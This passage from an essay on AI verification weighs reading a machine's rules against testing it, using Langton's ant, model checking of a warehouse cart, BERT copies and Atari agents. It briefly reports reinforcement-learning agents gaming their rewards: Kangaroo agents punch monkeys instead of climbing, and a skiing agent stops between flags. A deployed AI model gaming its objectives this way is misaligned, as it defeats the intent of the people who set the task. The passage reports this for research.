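Defenders of testing deal with novel situations by deliberately looking for them. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for engineers by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, asks for evidence that a model will keep meeting its requirements on inputs absent from its training data, and for a check on whether the tests cover the range of possible inputs. Some of the research it cites tests self-driving cars on altered scenes. One common technique, metamorphic testing, compares a machine's response to an original case with its response to an altered one. The tester needn't know the ideal steering angle on a given bend to know that light rain shouldn't send the car off the road. In the warehouse, the tester could darken the vest in a recording of a worker four metres ahead. The cart should still brake, but it won't if it follows rule B.

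A few altered tests can check many combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, glare or a wet floor, make more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of any two conditions. If a failure happens whenever two particular conditions coincide, at least one of the eight tests will expose it.

In adversarial search, a program alters a case, observes the machine's response, and keeps the alterations that bring the machine closer to failure. This can find failures that a random sample would miss for years. However, the cases aren't a random sample of real use, so the 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply, and a search may find no failures because the search itself was poor.

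Releasing the machine in stages provides test cases from real use while the number of people at risk is still small. The cart might start in one warehouse with a person walking beside it, then move to ten warehouses, then to a hundred. The 2026 method of simulating a language model's deployment is meant to provide some of the same benefit before release.

Once the machine is in general use, monitoring replaces testing. A good monitor checks for signs of trouble that appear before anyone is injured. It can flag unfamiliar inputs, such as the first pneumonia patient with a heart rate in the range missing from the data, even if nobody has seen the model's graph. It can also measure near misses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used signal temporal logic to specify that a robot arm pushing a bowl must have its tip above a set height whenever it registers contact, so that it doesn't touch the table.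 A program then calculated the margin by which each run met or broke this requirement. If that margin shrinks from month to month, operators have a warning before the first failure.

### Who chooses the alterations?

A supporter of reading can reply that somebody still has to decide what to alter. Darkening the vest exposes rule B, but an engineer who has never thought of visitors may not think to darken it. Choosing well also takes knowledge of the domain. Ashmore and colleagues point out that, for a self-driving car, varying the weather is a more meaningful test than varying the image contrast.

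In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint about language models, saying that researchers often find the models' shortcuts "by chance or intuition". In one of their examples, from 2018, programs had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, but the standard data allowed them to answer correctly from only one of the two sentences. Hiding a sentence exposed the shortcut without anyone reading the programs' rules, but someone first had to think of that test. Lee and colleagues hope that looking inside models will suggest such tests sooner.

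However, testers can get ideas for tests from accident reports, complaints and experience with similar machines as well as from reading rules, and sometimes they don't need an idea at all. Babic and colleagues imagine a fully readable program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. They argue that understanding this program would destroy trust in it. Few testers would suspect such a rule, though anyone who read the program would spot it. But if the patient's car is one of fifty facts that the program receives, a tester can find the rule without suspecting it, by resubmitting each patient with one fact at a time swapped for another patient's.

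A camera image does not come with such a list. It consists of many brightness values, none labelled "reflective vest", so a person or another program has to supply that concept before anyone can vary it. Reading the machine's rules would help a tester most here, but machines that work from images usually run on neural networks, whose rules are the hardest to read. What researchers find inside a network may also depend on the data they use to study it. Lee and colleagues describe an internal feature that researchers had linked to a language model's refusals in chats but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They therefore want claims about a model's inner workings to include predictions that a test could prove wrong.

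## The view that readable rules do not make behaviour foreseeable

Even a person who understands all of a machine's rules may not foresee what they will produce after many steps. People who stress this problem conclude that computers should do the predicting, since they can follow far more steps without making a mistake.

### Langton's ant

A standard example is a simulated ant that Christopher Langton introduced in 1986 in his work on artificial life. It moves on an endless grid of white and black cells and follows two rules, given here as Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, states them:

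- on a white cell, turn right, change the cell to black and move forward one cell;
- on a black cell, turn left, change the cell to white and move forward one cell.

Anyone can apply these rules. On an all-white grid, an ant facing north turns east, then south, then west, then north, and after four moves it is back in its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left and heads west.

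For about 500 steps the ant's trail is roughly symmetrical. The ant then wanders without visible order until about step 10,000, when it begins to repeat a sequence of 104 steps that carries it diagonally across the grid for ever, a path researchers call the highway. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not describe its long-term path without simulating it step by step. Even someone who ran the ant for 9,000 steps would have had no reason to expect the highway.

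In simulations, the highway has appeared from every starting pattern researchers have tried that has finitely many cells of the second colour, but nobody has proved that it appears from all such patterns.

Mathematicians have nevertheless proved some things about the ant from its rules, including that it eventually leaves any finite region. Etse shows that the colouring of a region never repeats while the ant is inside, so the ant must leave a region of d cells within 2^d steps. For a strip two cells high and ten long, this gives a limit of just over a million steps. A closer analysis of such strips lowers the limit to 54, and some starting patterns keep the ant inside for all 54 steps. People can therefore foresee some general facts without a simulation, but proving those facts took real mathematical work, and they don't explain the highway.

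The ant is also an unusual machine because, unlike a heater with three rules, it keeps rewriting the grid that it will later read. The example proves that short, clear rules do not guarantee foreseeable behaviour, but not that most machines are hard to predict. The ant is most like machines that alter their own surroundings, such as a program that edits files it will later use.

### Counting the paths

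Even a machine without the ant's peculiarities can have too many possible futures for a person to check. An agent with three choices at each of 30 steps has 3^30 possible paths, or about 2 × 10^14. A person checking one path a second would need about 6.5 million years. A computer checking a billion a second would finish in about 57 hours, but with 60 steps it would need more than a trillion years.

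This count can exaggerate the difficulty. Many policies give only one action in each situation, so the paths multiply only where the surroundings vary or a specification allows several actions. Different paths also lead to the same places. If the agent moves on a grid of 100 cells and its options depend only on its current cell, there are at most 100 × 30 = 3,000 combinations of cell and step, which a computer can examine instead of the paths.

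### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computers can't always predict a program's behaviour from its code either. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. Outputting "accelerate" for at least one input is such a property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has a property the theorem covers.

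Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output "accelerate". For any program X and its input, we could write a new program that runs X and then outputs "accelerate". The new program outputs "accelerate" only if X finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker can exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no general method can determine, for every AI model, whether its outputs will always meet a stated standard. But engineers can still prove that a particular program meets the standard, or build only programs of a kind that a computer can check.

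The theorem does not apply to finite decision trees, because they always stop after a limited number of questions and have a limited number of leaves. A computer can find out whether a tree can ever output "accelerate" by going to each leaf with that action and checking whether the conditions on the way there can all hold at once. A tree with 1,024 leaves needs at most 1,024 checks. The theorem also does not apply to a neural network with inputs of fixed size, because a computer could in principle try every input. But as Melo and colleagues note, an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. Two 32-bit readings, such as a car's position and velocity, have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

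A decision tree is exempt from the theorem only when the question is about a single action. Langton's ant follows a decision tree with one question and two leaves. Yet *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, shows that coloured cells can be arranged so that the ant's path carries out logical operations such as AND and NOT, and that combining these operations lets the ant perform any computation. There are therefore questions about its path that no algorithm can answer in every case.

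Their result requires an infinite starting pattern. Whether it also holds for finite patterns is an open question. If the highway always appears from a finite pattern, a computer can predict the ant's path by running it until the highway appears. If the ant is confined to a finite region, a computer can always determine whether it will reach a given cell.

Loops cause the same difficulty in AI agents, so Melo and colleagues recommend building agents that always stop after a limited number of steps. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this helps only with one fixed system, arguing that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a computer can in principle check a fixed finite system, though the check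 may take too long. The objection therefore matters mainly for machines that change, since their operators would have to check each new version.

### Easy and hard questions

A question that a computer can answer in principle may still take too long to answer in practice. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. "Hard" means that no known method is this fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

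| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k facts reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard |
| Is there any set of at most k facts that settles it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| With these facts fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

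A computer can answer the question in the top row for a tree by starting at the leaves and working upwards. At each fork it records the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. This is quick, because a tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 forks. For a network, no known shortcut works in every case, and trying every way to change ten facts out of 50 takes more than ten billion trials.

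These results give another reason to prefer decision trees to networks, since computers can work out a tree's consequences more easily. But some questions about readable models are still hard to compute. Finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is hard even for a tree, and that set may be exactly what a person wants when they ask "why?" Exact counting is hard for linear models, which people often regard as readable. Barceló and colleagues caution that their results describe worst cases and do not measure human understanding.

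### Measuring readability without people

Lipton argues that no type of model is readable in itself, because a deep decision tree or a long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact network. For example, a network with two inputs, four internal units and three outputs contains 27 numbers. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, so it takes far longer to read in full. However, finding a single action takes only ten tests in the tree, compared with 20 multiplications in the network.

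Kohler and colleagues measured running time and size in bytes instead of running studies with volunteers, which are expensive. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger neural networks on control exercises, simulated robots and video games. They then rewrote policies as plain programs that spell out every operation and carry them out one at a time, much as a person would. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when their sizes differed greatly.

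On the control exercises, trees did better than networks on running time, which agrees with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand. Networks could do better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

A policy's size and running time are easy to measure repeatedly, but a policy can do well on both and still be unforeseeable. Langton's ant would do extremely well because its two rules take up few bytes and run in an instant, yet its behaviour is hard to foresee. The measurements also don't capture what the rules mean. "If there is a reflection, brake" and "if the distance is under five metres, brake" are about equally short and fast, but only the second makes a warehouse cart stop for a visitor whose dark coat gives no reflection.

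### Model checking, step by step

With model checking, a computer can work out the consequences of a system's rules directly. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the computer explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system and either confirms that all of them meet a specification or produces one that doesn't.

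Consider an invented cart that measures the distance to a person ahead once a second. If the distance is five metres or more, the cart raises its speed by one metre per second, up to a maximum of three. Otherwise it lowers its speed by one, down to zero. It then travels for one second at the new speed. The rules look cautious, but even with a person who stands still, the result depends on the starting distance in a way that few readers would guess:

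| Starting distance | Distance after each second, in metres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 9, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1 | stops one metre away |
| 11 metres | 10, 8, 5, 2, 0 | hits the person |
| 12 metres | 11, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0 | hits the person |
| 13 metres | 12, 10, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1 | stops one metre away |

A tester who tried 10, 13, 16 and 19 metres would see no collision. A model checker would find one as follows:

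1. It lists the states. With distances from 0 to 20 metres and speeds from 0 to 3, there are 21 × 4 = 84.
2. It works out which state follows each one. For example, a cart 8 metres away at speed 2 will next be 5 metres away at speed 3.
3. It labels the states that the specification forbids, here those with distance 0 and a speed above 0.
4. It begins with every permitted starting state, say a cart at rest between 5 and 20 metres away, and marks the states that follow until no new ones turn up.
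5. If it has marked a forbidden state, it prints the path that led there, such as 11, 10, 8, 5, 2, 0. If not, the cart meets the specification in every run of the model.

An engineer could try other braking distances. At six metres the checker still finds collisions, but at seven it finds none. This proof assumes that the person stands still. If the person may step one metre towards the cart in any second, each state can lead to two others. Over 30 seconds there are more than a billion possible sequences of steps, but still only 84 states, so the check remains quick. The checker now finds a collision under the seven-metre rule too. If the cart is seven metres away at full speed and the person keeps walking towards it, they meet two seconds later.

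Larger machines have too many states for such a simple search. Each yes-or-no sensor added to this cart would double the number of states, so adding 20 would multiply the current 84 by about a million. Nobody could list every state that a camera image could produce, although researchers have other methods for proving facts about neural networks.

### Checking how an agent decides

In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, the University of Liverpool computer scientist Michael Fisher suggested a way to avoid most of those states. Engineers would put the important choices in a separate component with explicit beliefs and intentions, keep it as small as possible, and verify only that component. They would check its beliefs and intentions as well as its actions.

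In the warehouse, engineers might prove that whenever the cart's component believes a person is close ahead, it intends to brake. They would not need to list every aisle, coat and kind of lighting, because these affect the component only through its beliefs. Someone would still have to check whether those beliefs are true. If the cart recognises people by their reflective vests, it will still hit a visitor ahead who isn't wearing one, even though the proof is correct.

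Fisher thought that the rules of such a component stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that methods of proof scale less well. The proofs therefore become impractical before the rules become unreadable, which counts against leaving everything to computers. He hoped that a good logical language would reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

Fisher's approach works only if a machine has a separate component that makes the decisions. When he was interviewed, engineers were telling him that such components were becoming more common. Since then, deep neural networks have become prominent in robotics, and Manganaris and colleagues report that these networks are difficult to analyse with traditional formal methods.

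### Where the property comes from

The main objection to relying on computers is that people have to state the property to be proved. A cart that never moves satisfies the plausible requirement "The cart never touches anyone while moving." Adding "and it eventually reaches the shelf" rules that cart out but sets no deadline, so a delivery next year would still be allowed.

Manganaris and colleagues give a specification for an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at some point. A robot that first enters the break room after 10,000 rounds of the offices meets this specification. Whether the delay matters depends on the purpose of the visit, which the proof does not cover.

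Researchers who develop these methods acknowledge the problem. The office-robot survey calls behaving "as desired" a notion "fraught with ambiguity". Kohler and colleagues used random questions to time the verification of their networks, and they describe designing questions that cover all the risks as an open problem. Melo and colleagues propose replacing any output that fails a test with an acceptable one, but say the main difficulty is defining the test.

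People therefore still have to judge specifications, which the capture-the-flag volunteers got wrong more often than right. A model checker prints a path only if it breaks the stated specification, so it will not report a harm that nobody thought to forbid. For the paths it does print, a defender of model checking can reply that a bad outcome is easier to recognise than to foresee. For example, a reader can see the danger without knowing any logic when a cart's distance from a person goes 11, 10, 8, 5, 2, 0.

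Some of the questions that Barceló and colleagues studied avoid this difficulty because they need no specification. Suppose the warehouse cart follows rule B and has just braked for a worker in a reflective vest. An engineer could ask a computer for the smallest change that would have made the cart drive on, and the answer would be to remove the reflection. The engineer need not have thought of visitors beforehand, but must recognise that the cart should not drive on just because the reflection is missing. A computer can find the smallest change quickly even for a large decision tree. For a neural network, this may take far too long, and if the input is a camera image, the change may consist of scattered pixels that mean nothing to the engineer.

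## Does a high test score show what the machine will do elsewhere?

Any finite set of observations fits more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and people examine it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar example from arithmetic in 1982. His operation "quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has only ever added smaller numbers, all their past answers fit both operations, so those answers alone don't show whether the person will say that 68 and 57 make 125 or 5.

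Even if many rules fit the same test results, this may not cause trouble in practice, because a training method might favour the sensible rule so strongly that it never produces the others. Machine-learning researchers call a method underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. One way to check for this is to train the same model many times and compare how the resulting models behave outside the test set.

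### One hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a ready-made language model that Google released in 2018, for the same task. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the part that gives the final answer and in the order of the training examples.

Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The 100 copies performed similarly on 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data, scoring between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the examples. On 72 per cent of them, either all the copies were right or all were wrong.

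The researchers then tried examples designed to expose shortcuts, such as answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because they contain the same words but the first does not imply the second. On pairs like this, where the subject and object change places, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Even the best copy had not mastered the distinction, since guessing would have given 50 per cent.

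The copies performed reasonably consistently on five of the six main categories of new examples, but some of that consistency is misleading. Every copy was right at least 99 per cent of the time on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The word-matching shortcut also gives the correct answer on these pairs, so the scores don't show that the copies understood passive sentences.

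The ordinary score couldn't separate the copies because a difference on a rare kind of example barely changes it. If two copies' accuracy differs by d on a share s of the test examples, this changes the gap between their overall scores by s × d. Suppose one ordinary example in a thousand had a swapped subject and object. The test would contain about ten of them, and a copy that got 66 per cent right would gain six or seven correct answers over a copy that got none right. That is less than 0.07 percentage points, in a group whose scores already varied by 1.2 points. The difference would still matter a great deal to someone who used the model to check who had sued whom.

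The 100 copies seem to have learned different rules, not just the same rule with varying success. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used sentence structure fairly successfully and another that mostly matched words. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups' weights had settled in separate regions of low training error, with higher error between them. A researcher could therefore sort the copies by their weights, but would still need the word-order examples to learn which group used which rule.

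Choosing the copy with the best test score does not solve the problem, and it may not even give the best results on familiar examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training BERT 1,000 times on a different language task and testing the copies on two sets of examples from the same source. The copies in the top 15 per cent on one set did only 0.09 per cent better than average on the other. For a larger version of BERT, whose copies varied more, a good score on one set was a better guide to the score on the other.

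Other networks have shown the same pattern as BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Weber and colleagues with 50 copies of a network that replaced symbols. All 50 scored above 99 per cent on the ordinary test, but their scores on one set of unfamiliar examples ranged from almost 0 to over 90 per cent. In another experiment, with 5,000 networks, most failed to combine operations they had learned separately, though a few succeeded.

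All these networks are old and small by current standards, so their exact figures are out of date. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that the difficulty persists in newer language models, but their result doesn't measure how much copies of one large modern model would differ from each other. Measuring that would take a far more expensive experiment.

Overseers need to check a retrained model again, both by testing it and by reading its rules, even if the data, code and test score haven't changed. It is risky to assume that the new copy follows a sound rule found in the old one, and even riskier to infer one kind of model's rules from another kind's, as the pneumonia researchers did.

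### The Pong agent

Nobody read the rules of the BERT copies before testing them. In the video game Pong, researchers did find a shortcut by reading. Two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs to play this and eight other Atari games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. Their readable agents, which they call SCoBots, choose actions in stages:

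1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. In Pong, the important objects are the ball and the two paddles.
2. Functions that people have chosen in advance compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A decision tree uses these properties and relations to select an action.

A small neural network first learns the game by playing it. Another program then converts the network into the tree, which plays in the network's place.

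The SCoBots scored well in ordinary Pong, averaging 17.2. A game's score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. "Deep" agents, which are neural networks that work directly from the pixels, averaged 16.4. The human reference score was 14.6, and random play gives −20.7.

The researchers then traced how a SCoBot's tree had chosen a move. The choice depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and the tree seemed to largely ignore the ball. When they examined the opponent, they found that the game moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball with a small delay, so an agent that copies the opponent's height will usually be in the right place.

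Delfosse and colleagues ran 100,000 frames of random play and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights, which reaches 100 per cent when the points lie on a straight line, was 99.6 per cent. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 99.5 per cent. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how often both heights changed in the same direction between pairs of moments, was 96.4 per cent. This means they did so in about 98 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may also have been the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

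Anyone who knows this rule can work out what should happen if the link breaks. Suppose the opponent returns the ball and then stops at height 60, while the ball travels to height 140 on the agent's side. An agent that lines up with the opponent waits near 60 and misses. The paddle is 16 pixels high and the playing area is about 156, so the agent would hit about one ball in ten by luck.

The researchers tested their suspicion with altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to the level of random play. The deep agents had evidently learned to depend on seeing the opponent too, although nobody could tell this from reading their networks.

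People had tried to see what the deep agents were using by making importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. These maps show where the important pixels are, but not how the network uses them. They marked the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought that the agent was attending to everything a good player needs. But the maps could mark the opponent's paddle whether the agent aimed away from it or copied its height.

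The researchers fixed this simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects that the SCoBot could use before training it again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The shortcut had therefore not improved the score. In another experiment, the researchers left the opponent in but rewarded agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and these agents didn't come to rely on the opponent either.

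### What the reading contributed

Pong is good evidence for reading a machine's rules because people had already had ample opportunity to find the problem through testing. Atari games are the most common benchmark in reinforcement learning, and Pong is among the simplest of them, yet Delfosse and colleagues report that this dependence on the opponent was previously unknown. No number of ordinary matches could reveal it, because the game's opponent always follows the ball. The researchers had a reason to hide the opponent because they saw the odd entry in the tree.

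However, the people who read the tree had also built the agent. They had chosen the list of relations and knew the game well, and they did not ask anyone else to read the tree and predict the agent's failures. The case shows that experts can find a shortcut by reading, but not how often they would find one or see a problem where there was none.

The tree was also readable partly because it was given the objects' positions. The extractor took them from the game's memory, where they are almost perfectly accurate. A robot's camera provides no such positions. The researchers simulated a worse extractor that missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except one, though this test used versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree.

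People had also supplied the terms used in the tree's rules, including ready-made relations such as the distance between the paddles. Without these relations, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games. The researchers acknowledge that their lists of objects don't yet capture a maze, which an agent must navigate in Ms. Pac-Man. If the tree hadn't been given the distance between the paddles, the same dependence might have been spread over many comparisons of separate positions and been harder to spot.

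Even in Pong, reading was not enough to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. The path through the tree showed what had determined one move, but other branches might have used the ball when the opponent behaved strangely. Only testing the agent in an altered game showed that it had no useful fallback. The tree also did not show that copying the opponent was a mistake. Copying wins in ordinary Pong and is a fault only if people want an agent that can play other opponents.

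Testers have found similar problems without reading any rules. In a platform game called CoinRun, the agent is supposed to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, trained agents still headed for the end of the level. Someone could think of this test just by noticing that the coin was always in the same place.

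Sometimes watching an agent play is enough, and no special test is needed. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. Agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which anyone could see by watching them play but not from their scores. In Pong, by contrast, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks just like one that follows the ball.

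### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pong test to other games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of 33 Atari games. HackAtari alters a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. For example, it stops the opponent in Pong by repeatedly resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

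Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent that fails in a harder game may lack the skill, but the researchers argue that if it fails in an easier one, it was choosing its earlier actions for the wrong reasons. They tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 games, with 30 rounds of each.

To check that the changes were easy for people, the researchers recruited 160 players online and analysed results from 128, excluding those who stopped playing, dropped out or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The study covered 15 games, each with one change. People did better after the change in 13 of them. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

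The table gives scores before and after some of these changes. PPO and IMPALA are two standard ways of training deep agents.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (cross a road) | all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest (submarine) | no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
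| Pong | opponent stops after each return | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout (hit bricks with a ball) | paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Because a change can also affect what random play earns, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random score before comparing:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

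On this measure, −100 per cent means the agent now plays no better than random. In Freeway, random play earns 0 points normally and about 0.5 when the cars stand still. People therefore improved by about 99 per cent, while PPO fell by about 77 per cent.

Large drops were common. IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the others did worse. Some of the harmful changes were tiny. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels sideways, which people often don't notice, cut the average score of DQN, an older deep agent, from 4,173 to 475.

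Pong again shows how underspecification can mislead someone who chooses between two machines by their ordinary scores. PPO scores 18 in the normal game and IMPALA scores 9, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would pick PPO. But when the opponent stops moving after its returns, IMPALA still wins by 6 points, while PPO loses by 15.

The table's comparison with people has weaknesses. People always played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, which the agents could not. No group played the original game twice, so practice may explain part of people's improvement. The example instruction screen in the paper also describes the change ("All cars are stopped"), although the researchers asked players afterwards to identify it. Some games had as few as eight players, and people's scores varied widely. Still, practice and a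 hint for the human players can't explain why an agent that crosses a busy road 31 times crosses only 8 times when the traffic stops.

A drop in score may not always reveal a shortcut. In Pong, researchers had identified the signal that the agents depended on, and removing it ruined their play. But a network that has never encountered a road full of stationary cars may give arbitrary outputs because its training never determined what they should be. In Kangaroo, the agent probably fails because it learned to earn its points by punching monkeys, and the changed game has none to punch. An overseer who relied on the original score would be wrong in all three cases, but the repairs would differ, and the scores alone don't show which one is needed.

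### Readable agents in the altered games

SCoBots lost the least performance of any type of agent, about 20 per cent overall. Their performance fell by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing a game in terms of objects helps but is not enough, because most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance for agents of this kind.

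Changes of colour had little effect on the hand-guided SCoBots, and a reader could have predicted this because colour is not among the inputs that Delfosse and colleagues list for any of the nine games. The same reasoning applied to the racing program's unused sensors, but here it covers only the tree. If a camera and a detector supplied the objects, the detector might fail on a red ball, and a reader could not learn this from the tree.

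A 20 per cent drop also can't be compared directly with a deep agent's larger drop, because the measure compares each agent with its own earlier performance. An agent that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. IMPALA lost more than the SCoBots did, but on average it still scored above expert human level in the altered games. An overseer who cared only about results could reasonably prefer IMPALA, the unreadable agent, if the altered games resembled the conditions it would meet.

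HackAtari also supports the case for testing because it exposed failures in every type of agent, readable or not, without anyone studying their rules. Other researchers can now run the same games on new agents with little extra work. But researchers found the Pong test that inspired it by reading a decision tree. Blüml and colleagues also warn that, as HackAtari becomes popular, developers may end up with agents that fit its particular changes. A good score on HackAtari would then have the same weakness as a good score on the original games.

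An agent's robustness doesn't show how predictable it is. A SCoBot that fails whenever the opponent stops could still be perfectly predictable to someone who has read its tree. To measure how much reading the trees helps, researchers would have to give them to people before the altered games, ask which changes would do the most damage, and compare the answers with those of people who had seen only the scores. Neither team ran this experiment, though it would be the most useful one for the question of prediction.

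The closest thing to such a forecast in either study was wrong. Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent in a skiing game to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the next two. The agent learned to stop between the flags. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. They had written the first reward in plain terms, but discovered what it encouraged only by training an agent on it. Predicting from a reward is harder than predicting from a finished tree, because the reader has to guess which rules training will produce as well as what those rules will do.

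## Are the rules on display the ones the machine follows?

The decision tree that exposed the Pong agent's shortcut was also the program that chose its moves. In many other cases, people read rules fitted to a neural network's outputs, while the network itself makes the decisions. A reader can't tell the two kinds of rules apart from the wording, because rules look much the same whether they make a model's predictions or only describe them (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021, *Visualizing Rule Sets*).

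*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes a typical method for fitting such surrogate rules to a model that classifies cases. A program estimates how the facts in the training data are distributed and generates new cases to match. It records the model's answer to each one, then learns a list of rules that reproduces those answers, without using the correct answers. If the model has learned that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia, good surrogate rules will repeat the mistake.

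### How VIPER makes a tree from a network

Imitating a machine that acts is harder, because one wrong move can take the imitator into situations that the original never met. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in a method called VIPER:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
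2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
4. Look up the action that the network would take in each of these states, and add it to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and repeat from step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

When it fits a tree, VIPER favours the states where a mistake would cost most. It weights each state s by

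V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from that state, and min Q(s, a) is what it can expect after taking the worst action there. In Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (forks and leaves) that matched the network's perfect score of 21. A similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. On a simulated running robot, a tree scored 4,014 against its network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

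Bastani and colleagues also made a tree of only 31 nodes for a simplified Pong with no opponent. Both the tree and its network averaged a perfect score over 50 games. But a program that checked the tree's rules against the laws of the game found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a fork to the tree to fix this and proved that the new tree never loses.

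The check found a flaw in the tree that the network did not have. If the tree plays the game, it is no longer a surrogate, and the flaw is a real fault in the machine. If the network plays and the tree only describes it, the check gives a false alarm. A clean result would be no more reliable, because the network might have faults that the tree lacks. Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it has such faults.

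### What fidelity measures

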